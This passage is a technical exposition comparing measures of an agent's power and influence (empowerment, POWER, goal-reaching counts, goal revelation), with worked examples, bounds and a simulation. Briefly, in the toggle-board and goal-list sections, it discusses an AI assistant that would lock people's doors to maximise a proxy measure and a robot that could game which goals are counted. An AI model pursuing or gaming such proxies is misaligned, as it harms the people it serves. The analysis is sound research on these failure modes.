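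Randomness thus lowers empowerment only when it makes the agent's choice harder to infer from the outcome. This is reasonable for a measure of influence, but someone who wants one particular room would rather have a guaranteed route there than a coin toss. POWER with uniform rewards ranks the two guaranteed rooms higher, and empowerment does not.

The definition also uses only the agent's own actions and sensors. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who makes a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might see this happen, but if the person never perceives any effect, the definition doesn't count it as control. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe the quantity as the options "available and visible to the organism".

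In their grid, empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. An immovable box blocks some paths, which lowers five-step empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but can't see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

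Measuring empowerment through the agent's sensors makes sense for explaining how an animal might choose where to go, since the animal can use only what it perceives. It is less suitable for measuring how much someone can bring about. A person who posts a letter and never hears of it again may have changed the recipient's life, but this adds nothing to the sender's empowerment. A modeller can avoid the problem by measuring the agent's effect on the state of the world instead.

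Salge and colleagues hypothesise that a drive towards empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a range of goals, even though the drive has no task of its own. They don't regard the evidence as conclusive, and they note a clear exception, since an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state where its empowerment would be low. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) give what they call a partial answer, a lower bound on reward that holds in finite environments under one kind of reward prior.

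### Finding the best mix of actions

When outcomes are random, counting states is not enough, and measuring options requires finding the mix of actions that carries the most information. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) illustrates this with three states and two actions. In state 1, the possible outcomes of the two actions overlap. In state 2, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to state 3, which it can never leave.

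Jung and colleagues convert the information into an effective number of outcomes, so 1 bit becomes 2 outcomes. The table gives this number first for the best mix of action sequences, then for an equal mix.

| Starting state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.71, 1.70 | 2.17, 1.93 | 2.10, 1.81 | 2.05, 1.58 | 2.02, 1.38 |
| State 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1.75 | 2, 1.45 | 2, 1.26 | 2, 1.14 |
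| State 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

From state 2, the agent can either stay or fall into state 3, so it has two possible outcomes at every horizon. But only one of the 32 sequences of five actions keeps it in state 2. If the agent chose all 32 equally often, it would almost always end up in state 3, and its final state would carry little information about its choice. That information is greatest when the agent gives half the probability to the one sequence that keeps it in state 2.

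The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mix by repeated correction. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution p differs from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_s p(s) · log₂ (p(s) / q(s))

The algorithm starts by giving every action sequence the same probability and calculates the resulting overall distribution of outcomes. It then calculates the divergence of each sequence's own outcomes from this distribution, multiplies the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes sequences with distinctive outcomes more likely. The algorithm repeats these steps with the new probabilities until the estimated capacity stops changing.

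In another example from Jung and colleagues, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses each action equally often, its choice carries only 0.08 bits of information about the resulting state. The rare state then has a probability of 0.01, so the algorithm corrects the mix by multiplying the last action's probability by 100 and the others' by about 1.01. After rescaling, the last action has a probability of ½ and the other 99 share the rest. This mix reaches the capacity of 1 bit after one round.

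Most cases need more rounds. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes each round as two updates. The first works out how likely each action sequence is to have caused each outcome, and the second favours the sequences that are easiest to identify. The error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. The number of sequences is a bigger obstacle. An agent with five actions has almost ten million sequences of ten steps, and in the version that Jung and colleagues use, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

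### The choice of horizon

The house with three rooms and a trapdoor shows a more basic problem. Nobody there can stand still except in the pit. From the hall, a person can be in any of four places after one step, which gives 2 bits, but after two steps they must be back in the hall or in the pit, which gives 1 bit. From a room, the first step must be into the hall, which gives 0 bits, but after two steps the person can be in any of the three rooms or the pit, which gives 2 bits.

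| Person is in | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| A room | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Pit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The hall ranks above a room at every odd horizon and below it at every even one, so a longer horizon doesn't settle the ranking. Turner and colleagues object to empowerment because the horizon n is arbitrary, the measure doesn't account for the agent's discount factor γ, and the limit as n grows may not exist. In their example, as in the house, the score depends on whether n is odd or even. POWER, by contrast, always has a limit as γ approaches 1.

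As a possible repair, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the information that actions carry into the whole trajectory instead of the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment this way and also make the agent "closed-loop", meaning that it can react to what it sees, whereas an "open-loop" agent must fix its actions in advance.

The difference matters when events along the way are random. Suppose a lift takes a person to one of two floors at random. On the lower floor, the left door leads to the library and the right door to the gym, and on the upper floor they are reversed. A person who must choose "left" or "right" before entering the lift has 0 bits, because either choice leads to each place half the time, while a person who can look at the floor number first has 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that their closed-loop measure is never lower than the open-loop one,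 because the agent can always ignore what it sees, and the final state is part of the trajectory.

In a deterministic world, their measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. There are 4, 4, 13 and 13 trajectories from the hall over one, two, three and four steps, and 1, 4, 4 and 13 from a room, so a room never ranks above the hall. The measure also handles Turner and colleagues' counterexample to empowerment, a fork where an early choice may or may not restrict a later one. But it counts every detour as a separate option. On the open grid, all 3,125 sequences of five actions produce different trajectories, so the agent has 11.6 bits instead of 5.93, although it can still end up in only 61 cells. The modeller also still has to choose a horizon, and the number of bits usually keeps growing with it.

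### Stopping at a random time

Ji and colleagues avoid fixing a horizon by letting the process stop at random. It continues at each step with probability γ, and they record the state in which it stops. A policy's distribution over stopping states is exactly its occupancy. The agent chooses a skill Z at the start, which is a policy that can react to what happens along the way, and potential empowerment is the most information that this choice can carry to the stopping state S₊:

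E_pot(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

The maximum is over all sets of skills and all ways of mixing them.

If K absorbing states are one step away, potential empowerment is γ · log₂ K. For four such states at γ = 0.9, it is 1.8 bits instead of 2, because the process has a one in ten chance of stopping before the agent moves. In the house with the trapdoor, potential empowerment at γ = 0.9 is 1.26 bits in the hall, 1.02 in a room and 0 in the pit. The alternation between odd and even steps disappears because the random stopping time averages over both. As γ approaches 1, the values for the hall and the rooms both approach 1.45 bits.

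This answers the objection that there may be no limit. It still requires choosing a timescale, now through γ instead of n, but POWER and the discounted count also require a discount factor. The choice can affect which states score highest. In a gridworld that Ji and colleagues divide with a wall, potential empowerment at γ = 0.5 is high both in the doorway and in the middle of each half. At γ = 0.95, it is highest around the doorway.

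Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of skills carries when the agent is equally likely to use each one. Suppose a person in the hall knows only two skills, walking back and forth to one of the rooms and dropping into the pit. At γ = 0.9 their effective empowerment is 0.80 bits, although the hall's potential empowerment is 1.26. If they also learn to visit the other two rooms, it rises to 1.24. A small gap remains because the best mix of the four skills uses the pit about a third of the time rather than a quarter. Ji and colleagues prove that this kind of gap disappears if skills have labels from a continuous range, since a larger part of the range can then stand for a behaviour that should be used more often.

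The distinction helps with the safe whose combination nobody in the room knows. Suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations and only one opens the safe. A single attempt then has a capacity of 1 bit, even for someone who doesn't know the right combination. If that person's skills are the 1,000 combinations and they pick one at random, the attempt carries about 0.01 bits. Like suboptimal POWER, effective empowerment depends on what the agent knows how to do, but calculating it doesn't require any reward functions.

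An agent that seeks potential empowerment can behave very differently from one that exercises the control it has. Ji and colleagues compare the two on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. The first climbs to the top, where many routes are open to it, while skills with high effective empowerment lead down from the top in different directions. Leibfried and colleagues draw the same distinction between seeking states with many possible successors and choosing actions that carry information.

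### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues also give potential empowerment a geometric meaning. Let P(s) be the set of all occupancies that an agent could produce from s, and let q be any probability distribution over states. Their theorem is

E_pot(s) = min_q max_{p ∈ P(s)} D(p ‖ q)

Suppose someone has to predict where the agent will be when the process stops, without knowing which skill it has chosen. If their prediction is q and the agent's occupancy is p, D(p ‖ q) measures the prediction's error. Potential empowerment is the smallest worst-case error that any prediction can achieve. In this sense it is the radius of P(s), although KL divergence isn't a true distance, because D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) usually differ.

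The proof extends a standard result about channels. Let p_z be the occupancy that skill z produces, and let p̄ be the average of these occupancies over the mix of skills. For any prediction q,

E_z[D(p_z ‖ q)] = I(Z; S₊) + D(p̄ ‖ q)

A divergence is never negative, so the skills' average divergence from q is at least I(Z; S₊). For the best set and mix of skills, every prediction therefore has an error of at least E_pot(s) for some skill. If the prediction is p̄ for this mix, no reachable occupancy is further than E_pot(s) from it. Adding a little of a more distant occupancy to the mix, as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would do, would increase I(Z; S₊), which this mix already maximizes.

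Starting from the hall with γ = 0.9, the best prediction assigns a probability of 0.387 to the hall, 0.106 to each room and 0.294 to the pit. Walking back and forth between the hall and any one room produces an occupancy 1.26 bits from this prediction, and so does dropping into the pit. Starting from the pit, only one occupancy is possible, so it can be predicted perfectly and the radius is 0.

The centre in the theorem is the distribution q, not the starting state, although Ji and colleagues say the theorem shows that highly empowered states are central. A state's position on a map matters only through the occupancies an agent can produce from there.

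In one of their gridworld experiments, an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top gives access to parts of the grid it can't otherwise enter. A policy that maximises potential empowerment picks up the key and then goes to the middle of the room. Without the key, the agent would have lower potential empowerment on the same square because it could reach fewer places. The agent therefore collects a tool before it has any task that requires one.

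## How far the measures agree

Suppose a person can choose any of K rooms, is certain to reach it, and can stay there for good. The number of attainable goals, POWER and empowerment all rise with K, so they rank any two such situations in the same order. Where the measures agree, one can calculate the easiest and use it in place of the others. The easiest is usually the sum of goal-reaching values, which needs one optimal policy per goal, whereas empowerment needs a search for the best mix of behaviours. The measures can disagree when outcomes are uncertain or delayed, but they still constrain each other, and some of the constraints are simple to prove.

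### An upper bound on empowerment

Suppose an agent chooses a behaviour z, after which outcome s has probability p(s|z). Let p(s) be the overall probability of s, given how often the agent makes each choice. The information that the choice carries is the average of log₂(p(s|z)/p(s)) over choices and outcomes. Now let m(s) be the best chance of s that any choice gives, max_z p(s|z). Putting m(s) in place of p(s|z) can only increase the average, so

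I(Z; S) ≤ Σ_s p(s) · log₂(m(s)/p(s)) ≤ log₂ Σ_s p(s) · m(s)/p(s) = log₂ Σ_s m(s)

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The last expression does not depend on the agent's mix of choices, so the bound also holds for the best mix, and therefore for empowerment. Since m(s) is the agent's best chance of success when s is its goal, the information the agent can send is at most the logarithm of the sum of these chances over all goals.

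This applies directly to potential empowerment, where the outcome is the state in which the process stops. The largest occupancy that any policy gives to g is 1 − γ times the per-step goal-reaching value, so

E_pot(s) ≤ log₂[(1 − γ) · Σ_g V_step(s, g)]

At γ = 0.9 in the house with the trapdoor, the sum for the hall is 2.85 and the bound is 1.51 bits. First-arrival values are never smaller than per-step values on this scale, so they give a second, looser bound.

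| Person is in | Potential empowerment | Bound from per-step values | Bound from first-arrival values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.26 bits | 1.51 bits | 2.20 bits |
| A room | 1.02 bits | 1.41 bits | 2.11 bits |
| Pit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The per-step bound is also exact on the one-way ring of five rooms. There is never a choice of move there, so the bound and the quantity it bounds are both 0. The first-arrival bound on the same ring is 2.03 bits.

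Heitzig and Potham prove that a person's individual power is at least their empowerment if the person makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person always picks the best action. For potential empowerment, the first-arrival bound extends this result to any number of steps. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that a similar result holds for a measure that adds up the information from each step, but the argument above doesn't cover that measure.

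Both conditions on the person matter. Someone choosing between two coin tosses that lead to four different rooms has 1 bit of empowerment, but an individual power of 0 at ζ = 2. What Heitzig and Potham prove for larger ζ is that individual power is at least the maximum of

I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) · H(S | A)

over all mixes of actions. The second term takes off ζ − 1 bits for each bit of uncertainty about what an action will lead to. For the coin tosses at ζ = 2 this gives 1 − 1 = 0, and for a person at the four-way spinner it gives 0 − 2 = −2, exactly their individual power in each case. The inequality can also fail when people make mistakes. The customer who presses the right one of nine buttons 56 per cent of the time has a power of 2.32 bits at ζ = 1, although the machine's empowerment is 3.17.

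### The same sum in the study of secrets

The upper bound also appears in information theory, as a measure of how much an observation can help an eavesdropper guess a secret. For example, when someone types a password over a remote connection, an eavesdropper may be able to see when each keystroke is sent but not which key it was. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) consider the ratio of the eavesdropper's chance of guessing a secret with the observation to the chance without it. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all secrets that depend on the hidden input, and prove that it equals log Σ_y max_x p(y|x), where x is the input and y the observation.

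A simple example shows why the same sum appears in both problems. Suppose an onlooker sees an agent's final state s and tries to guess which of M equally likely behaviours it chose. The best guess is the behaviour most likely to lead to s, and it is right with probability (1/M) · Σ_s m(s). Without seeing the final state, the onlooker would be right with probability 1/M. Seeing it therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by Σ_s m(s), which is also the sum of the agent's chances of success at reaching each state.

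Leakage can be much larger than information. In the dark hall, where a person enters the wrong room one time in ten, the summed chances are 1.8, so the bound is 0.85 bits against an empowerment of 0.53. If the person enters the intended room only 51 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.029 bits and the empowerment is 0.0003, about a hundred times less. This ratio grows as the two rooms approach equal odds, because a slight influence over the outcome improves the person's chances in proportion to its size, while the information it carries shrinks with the square of its size. Issa and colleagues use the same kind of example to prove that leakage can exceed any fixed multiple of the information.

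An example credited to Smith shows that the two measures can disagree when every action has a fixed outcome. It can be restated with two vending machines, each with 256 buttons. On the first, 32 buttons each deliver a different product and the other 224 all deliver a 33rd. The second offers four products, with 64 buttons for each. If a customer presses buttons uniformly at random, the mutual information between button and product is 1.17 bits for the first machine and 2 bits for the second. Effective empowerment wrongly ranks the second machine higher because it weights a given set of skills equally. Empowerment avoids this error by using the best mix of buttons, which gives log₂ 33, or 5.04 bits, for the first machine.

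The bound is exact whenever each choice always leads to the same outcome. It can also be exact when outcomes are random. Issa and colleagues show that leakage equals information if every choice that can produce a given outcome does so with the same probability, and the total weight of the choices that can produce an outcome is the same for every outcome. The two coin tosses with no room in common meet both conditions. If they share one room, the summed chances are 1.5, and the bound of 0.58 bits is a little above the empowerment of 0.5 bits.

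### A lower bound from attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, showing that anyone who can reliably attain many different goals must have some empowerment. In their proof, a person has one of N equally likely goals, and an imaginary onlooker watches what happens without knowing which goal it is. Goal revelation is the amount of information about the goal that the onlooker gets from the trajectory, the sequence of states.

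Suppose that no trajectory attains two of the goals. The onlooker can then guess that the person wanted whatever they attained, and this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality turns the error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. If the guess is wrong with probability e, it takes at most h(e) bits to say whether it was wrong, where h(e) is the entropy of a split between e and 1 − e. In the fraction e of cases where it was wrong, it takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits to say which of the other goals was the true one. So goal revelation is at least

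log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

where 1 − e is the average capability over the N goals. (If the average is below 1/N, no better than a blind guess, the floor is 0.) Raising ζ above 1 lowers the average of C^ζ, which gives a lower floor that is still valid.

Suppose a person can enter any of four rooms, but only one, and has an average chance of 0.8 of getting the room they want. Then e is 0.2, and the lower bound on empowerment is 2 − 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.96 bits. If the four rooms are the only possible outcomes, the upper bound is log₂(4 × 0.8) = 1.68 bits. Empowerment lies between these bounds, and its exact value depends on what happens when an attempt fails.

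| Where a failed attempt leads | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Any of the other three rooms, equally often | 0.96 bits |
| One particular other room, with the rooms in pairs | 1.28 bits |
| The same landing, whichever room was wanted | 1.6 bits |
| A separate corridor for each room | 2 bits |

The person succeeds equally often in all four cases. In the last case, even a failure shows which room they were trying for, so their choice carries the full 2 bits. This can exceed 1.68 because the corridors are extra outcomes, which the upper bound has to include.

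### From attainment to empowerment

The floor limits goal revelation directly, and empowerment only through two further steps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues arrange four quantities in a chain, each no larger than the next:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, with the whole trajectory as the outcome. Directed information sums, over all time steps, the information that the actions so far provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states already provide. It doesn't count the effect of states on actions. If a person opens an umbrella whenever it rains, their actions are strongly correlated with the weather, but the directed information from umbrella to weather is zero.

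Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Directed information in turn can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is its maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour.

A person who follows a fixed plan for each goal adds no randomness of their own, so their directed information equals their goal revelation. With N goals, this is at most log₂ N bits, however much else they could influence. But their empowerment can be arbitrarily large if they control many things that are irrelevant to all their goals.

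The assumptions behind the floor are fairly restrictive. The goals must be equally likely, none may already be attained at the start, and no trajectory may attain two of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues meet the last condition by counting only the first goal a person reaches. In the house with the trapdoor, this works well from the hall, where the other four places are each one step away and the floor is the full 2 bits. From a room, every route goes through the hall. If the goals are the hall, the other two rooms and the pit, only the hall can be reached first, so the average capability is ¼ and the floor is 0, even though the person can reach all four places within two steps.

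They also prove a second floor that allows goals to overlap. Let P be the probability that a person attains the goal they are pursuing, and K the average number of goals that a trajectory attains, wanted or not. A goal picked at random would be attained with probability q = K/N. Goal revelation is then at least

P · log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

If the person in the room has two steps, they always reach their goal, so P is 1. When their goal is the hall, they go there and step back. That trip attains one goal, and each of the other trips attains two because it passes through the hall, so K is 1.75. The floor is log₂(4/1.75) = 1.19 bits. True goal revelation is 2 bits because the four trajectories are all different.

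P and K can both be estimated from records of what people wanted and what they got, but the first floor depends on how people would do with goals they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the second floor to monitor how much power the users of an AI system retain, but not as a training target, since that would corrupt the measurement. Even as a monitor, the second floor needs careful interpretation, because it is 0 when P equals q and rises as P moves away from q in either direction. A person who fails more often than chance would predict therefore also gets a positive score.

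### A scrambled interface

An extreme case of such failure shows why neither floor lets us infer high capability from high goal revelation. Suppose a machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. Each works 90 per cent of the time, and when either fails, the machine stops in the same way. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, the average capability is 0.9, and the first floor is 0.53 bits. Now suppose someone swaps the wires and the person keeps pressing the buttons as before. The person gets the wrong drink or nothing, so their capability and the floor both drop to zero. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an onlooker who knows about the swap can still tell what the person wanted whenever a drink comes out.

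Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of equally likely goals. Changing which goal leads to which trajectory doesn't change how much the trajectory reveals about the goal. But if pursuing one goal never attained another before the change, and every goal now leads to a different goal's trajectory, every capability falls to zero. Therefore, no calculation from goal revelation alone can guarantee that people get what they want.

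They treat this as a reason to prefer measures based on attainment, but it supports only some of those measures. The averaged goal-reaching value and POWER don't change after the swap either. Both assume the best policy for each goal, and the best policy on the rewired machine is to press the other button, which works 90 per cent of the time. Individual power drops only because it uses a model of what the person will actually do. If the person notices the swap after one wrong drink and the model allows for that, their power recovers. The example separates measures that include a person's mistakes from measures that don't, which is different from separating measures based on goals from measures based on information.

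### From information to reward

Ji and colleagues connect empowerment to average reward. They give each state an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and let the agent pick its best skill once it knows the rewards. The return of a skill is the average reward under its occupancy, which is 1 − γ times its discounted total. Their theorem is that the best skill's return, averaged over reward functions, is at least about half the information that the skills carry, measured in nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and a bit is 0.69 nats.)

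The proof compares any one skill with a policy that picks a skill at random. Both have an expected return of 0, so the better of the two earns, on average, half the typical gap between them. The best skill does at least as well as that. The gap is large if different skills lead to different places, which also makes the skills informative. The rest of the proof shows that the information can't be large unless the gaps are large too.

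For the hall at γ = 0.9, empowerment is 1.26 bits, or 0.87 nats, so the theorem guarantees an average best return of at least 0.43. The true average is about 1.5. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the bound became tighter as the agent gained control over where it went, and looser as the number of distinct skills grew.

The theorem also depends on the rewards being independent. Suppose K rooms always give the same reward, and only its size varies. A person choosing among them has log₂ K bits of influence over where they end up but gains nothing from choosing. Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards vary unequally, the guarantee shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance in any direction, which is zero in this example.

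The theorem doesn't apply directly to POWER, because normally distributed rewards have no upper limit and POWER is defined for bounded ones. Any similar lower bound on POWER would also have to depend on how long the options last. Suppose a landing opens onto a hundred rooms, and the floor of every room gives way after one step and drops the person into the same pit. One-step empowerment on the landing is 6.6 bits. At γ = 0.9 with uniform rewards, POWER is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.549, barely above the minimum of 0.5. Potential empowerment is also low, at 0.6 bits, because the process has only a 9 per cent chance of stopping while the person is in a room.

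### Two certain rooms or three uncertain ones

Ji and colleagues point out that their theorem is a bound and doesn't guarantee that empowerment and average best return rank states alike. In their example, one state offers a choice of two certain outcomes. Another offers three, but an agent aiming for any one of them reaches it only 23 times in 30 and otherwise lands in one of the other two with equal probability. Empowerment is higher in the first state (1 bit against 0.57), but the average best return is higher in the second (0.95 against 0.80).

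This reversal depends on the variance in the reward prior. Ji and colleagues set the variance of each reward equal to the number of outcomes, so rewards are more spread out in the state with three. If the variance is 1 in both states, the return is 0.56 with two outcomes and 0.55 with three, and the state with two comes first on both measures. With equal variances, the order reverses only if the agent in the state with three outcomes hits its target more than 7 times in 9, as it would with an accuracy of 0.8.

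All three views of power then give different results in the example. The table compares them for a person who stays permanently in whichever room they reach, and it counts only the rooms as outcomes.

| Choice | Summed chances of success | POWER, uniform rewards | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, always right | 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| Three rooms, right 23 times in 30 | 2.3 | 0.663 | 0.57 bits |
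| Three rooms, right 8 times in 10 | 2.4 | 0.675 | 0.66 bits |
| Three rooms, right 9 times in 10 | 2.7 | 0.713 | 1.02 bits |

Each measure gives three rooms the higher value once the person is accurate enough, but the accuracy needed differs. The threshold is 2/3 for the count, 7/9 for POWER with uniform rewards, and about 0.9 for empowerment. The threshold for POWER changes with the prior. It is 0.73 for exponential rewards and approaches 2/3 as good rooms become very rare, because POWER is then close to a count.

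Missing a target affects the three measures differently. For the count, a miss is just a lost success. For POWER, the person also lands in one of the other rooms at random, which may be nearly as good, but a person with three rooms had less to gain from the third than from the second. For empowerment, a miss makes the choice harder to infer from the outcome, and even rare misses make it much harder. Someone who wants to know how often a person will get what they ask for has no reason to penalise misses as heavily as empowerment does.

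The measures can also disagree in deterministic environments. The restaurant with two set menus and the one where diners combine courses freely have the same discounted count. They also have the same potential empowerment, 0.17 bits at γ = 0.9, because the process stops at one course and the outcome doesn't show which dishes went together. POWER ranks the second restaurant higher, as would the trajectory version of empowerment, which gives it 2 bits and the first restaurant 1.

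### What a bound says about a ranking

Bounds can rank two states only if the lowest possible value for one is above the highest possible value for the other. Suppose two people each choose among four rooms, with no other outcomes. If the first gets the room they want 80 per cent of the time, their empowerment is at least 0.96 bits. The second person's is at most log₂(4c) bits, where c is their average chance of success, and this is below 0.96 only if c is below 0.49. When the success rates are closer than that, they don't determine who has more empowerment. For example, if the second person succeeds 70 per cent of the time and each failure leads to one particular other room, they have 1.12 bits, which is more than the first person's 0.96 bits when the first person's failures are spread evenly over the other rooms.

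The bounds are most useful at the extremes. If the summed chances of success are 1, as when nobody has any choice, empowerment is 0. If a person can reach each of N separate goals with certainty, their empowerment is at least log₂ N. Between these extremes, rankings have to be compared case by case.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in a simulation, published in November 2026, with 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state a person chooses once among eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with its own randomly drawn probabilities. Any of the outcomes can be the person's goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to attain it. The average empowerment was 0.585 bits, the average goal revelation 0.497 and the average floor 0.274. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as mathematically required.

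With five equally likely goals, an onlooker started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. On average, 1.69 bits remained because noise in the environment meant that different actions could lead to the same outcome, and another 0.14 bits remained because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

The average individual power was 1.23 bits. Since every outcome was a goal and ζ was 1, this was also the average upper bound on empowerment. The average lower and upper bounds were about 0.95 bits apart, which is more than the average empowerment, so the bounds could rarely have shown which of two typical states had more empowerment.

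The measures nonetheless agreed fairly well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 81% | 41.8% |
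| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | 79% | not reported |

The last row is the most informative for comparing the count with empowerment. In this simulation the floor rises whenever the summed chances of success rise, so it ranks states in the same order as the averaged goal-reaching value. The count and empowerment therefore disagreed about roughly one pair in five.

Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues undersell the measures' agreement on the best state when they compare it to a coin flip. When the measures picked different states, the choices were usually close in rank. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

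Agreement was weaker in larger environments, where the first two correlations in the table fell to 0.70 and 0.56 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Agreement was stronger, at 0.81 and 0.72, when each action tended to have one likely outcome. This fits the fact that the count and empowerment coincide for a single choice when each action's result is certain. The simulation left out two known causes of disagreement, since every outcome mattered to some goal and nobody had swapped the wires. Because each person made only one choice, the simulation also couldn't test how the measures compare when options take different lengths of time to reach.

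## What counts as one option

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' simulation, every outcome was a possible goal. Most environments also contain differences that matter to nobody, such as whether a lamp is on in an empty room. A modeller can include these differences in the states or leave them out, and this choice can change every measure discussed so far.

### A light that anyone can switch

Suppose the person in the flat can turn a light on or off by phone, from anywhere and as part of any action, and the light affects nothing else. Each of the four places becomes two states, one with the light on and one with it off. With no discounting, the number of reachable states doubles, from four to eight in the hall and from one to two in the street. Empowerment rises by exactly one bit in both places, because log₂ 2K = log₂ K + 1. With γ near 1 and independent uniform rewards, POWER rises from 0.8 to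 0.889 in the hall and from 0.5 to 0.667 in the street. Someone locked out with a phone therefore scores the same as someone without one who can choose between two rooms.

When γ is near 1, splitting every state in two doesn't change the averaged goal-reaching value, because the number of reachable states and the total number of states both double. But this holds only if the extra detail is spread evenly. If the modeller divides the street into 97 paving stones and leaves the three indoor places whole, a person confined to the street can reach 97 of 100 states instead of 1 of 4, and their average rises from 0.25 to 0.97.

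A light that works everywhere doesn't affect how the count or empowerment ranks places, because it adds the same amount to each, but switches that work in only one place can change the ranking. A prison cell with ten light switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, so without discounting, the prisoner outranks someone who can go anywhere in a town with 1,000 addresses. If flipping a switch takes one step, discounting at γ = 0.9 only reduces the prisoner's count to 1.9¹⁰, or about 613.

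It also matters whether the agent controls the extra detail. Suppose the light instead comes on at random, half the time, whatever the person does. Empowerment stays the same, because the light carries no information about the person's choices. With γ near 1, the per-step count also stays the same, because someone who settles in the kitchen spends half their time with the light on and half with it off. The first-arrival count still doubles, because the person can wait in the kitchen until the light changes. This is another reason to prefer the per-step convention for measuring power.

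### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which useless switches outweigh everything a person wants. The person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms, and each of their possible goals is to enter a particular room. A board next to them has seven switches, all off. At each of three steps they can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and once they enter a room they stay there. An assistant can either make the switches work and keep the doors locked, or unlock the doors and disable the switches.

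If the switches work, the person can do eight distinguishable things at each step: flip one of the seven switches, or change nothing. Over three steps, that gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment in the closed-loop version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use. If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

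| Measure | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole trajectory | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, final state only | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Reachable states, no discounting or time limit | 128 | 5 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards, γ near 1 | 0.992 | 0.833 |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals the person can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

An assistant would lock all four doors if it maximised empowerment, the number of reachable states, or POWER with an independent reward for every state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board has the higher empowerment whenever there are more switches than goals, for any number of steps, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

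The person could use the switches to signal which of the four rooms they want, but this assistant keeps the doors locked whatever the signal. Even if the assistant responded, naming one room would take only 2 of the 9 bits.

### Counting only stated goals

Counting only the four goals gives the right answer, 0 against 4. "Be in the first room" is a single goal that covers all 128 settings of the board. Recording the switches splits each goal into more states but doesn't change anyone's chance of reaching it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power also relies on a stated list of possible goals.

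The result then depends on which goals are listed. If rescuers could see the board's lights, someone trapped in the hub might want to reach the switches far more than the rooms, yet the switches would add nothing to the value measured with the four-room list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different list gives different numbers and that they did not consider goals outside their own. They also warn that a robot maximising individual power could game the choice of list.

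Including every conceivable goal doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose every set of states counts as a goal, and a person can reach K of the N states, with no discounting. The only goals they can't attain are the sets that contain none of those K states, so the attainable share is 1 − 2^(−K). That is half for someone who can reach one state and 99.9 per cent for someone who can reach ten. This ranks people in the same order as counting states does, and the free light still doubles K. At the other extreme, a list with one goal that covers every state gives everybody a power of 0 bits. To make a useful list, somebody has to decide which distinctions to keep and which to leave out.

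### States that record the whole history

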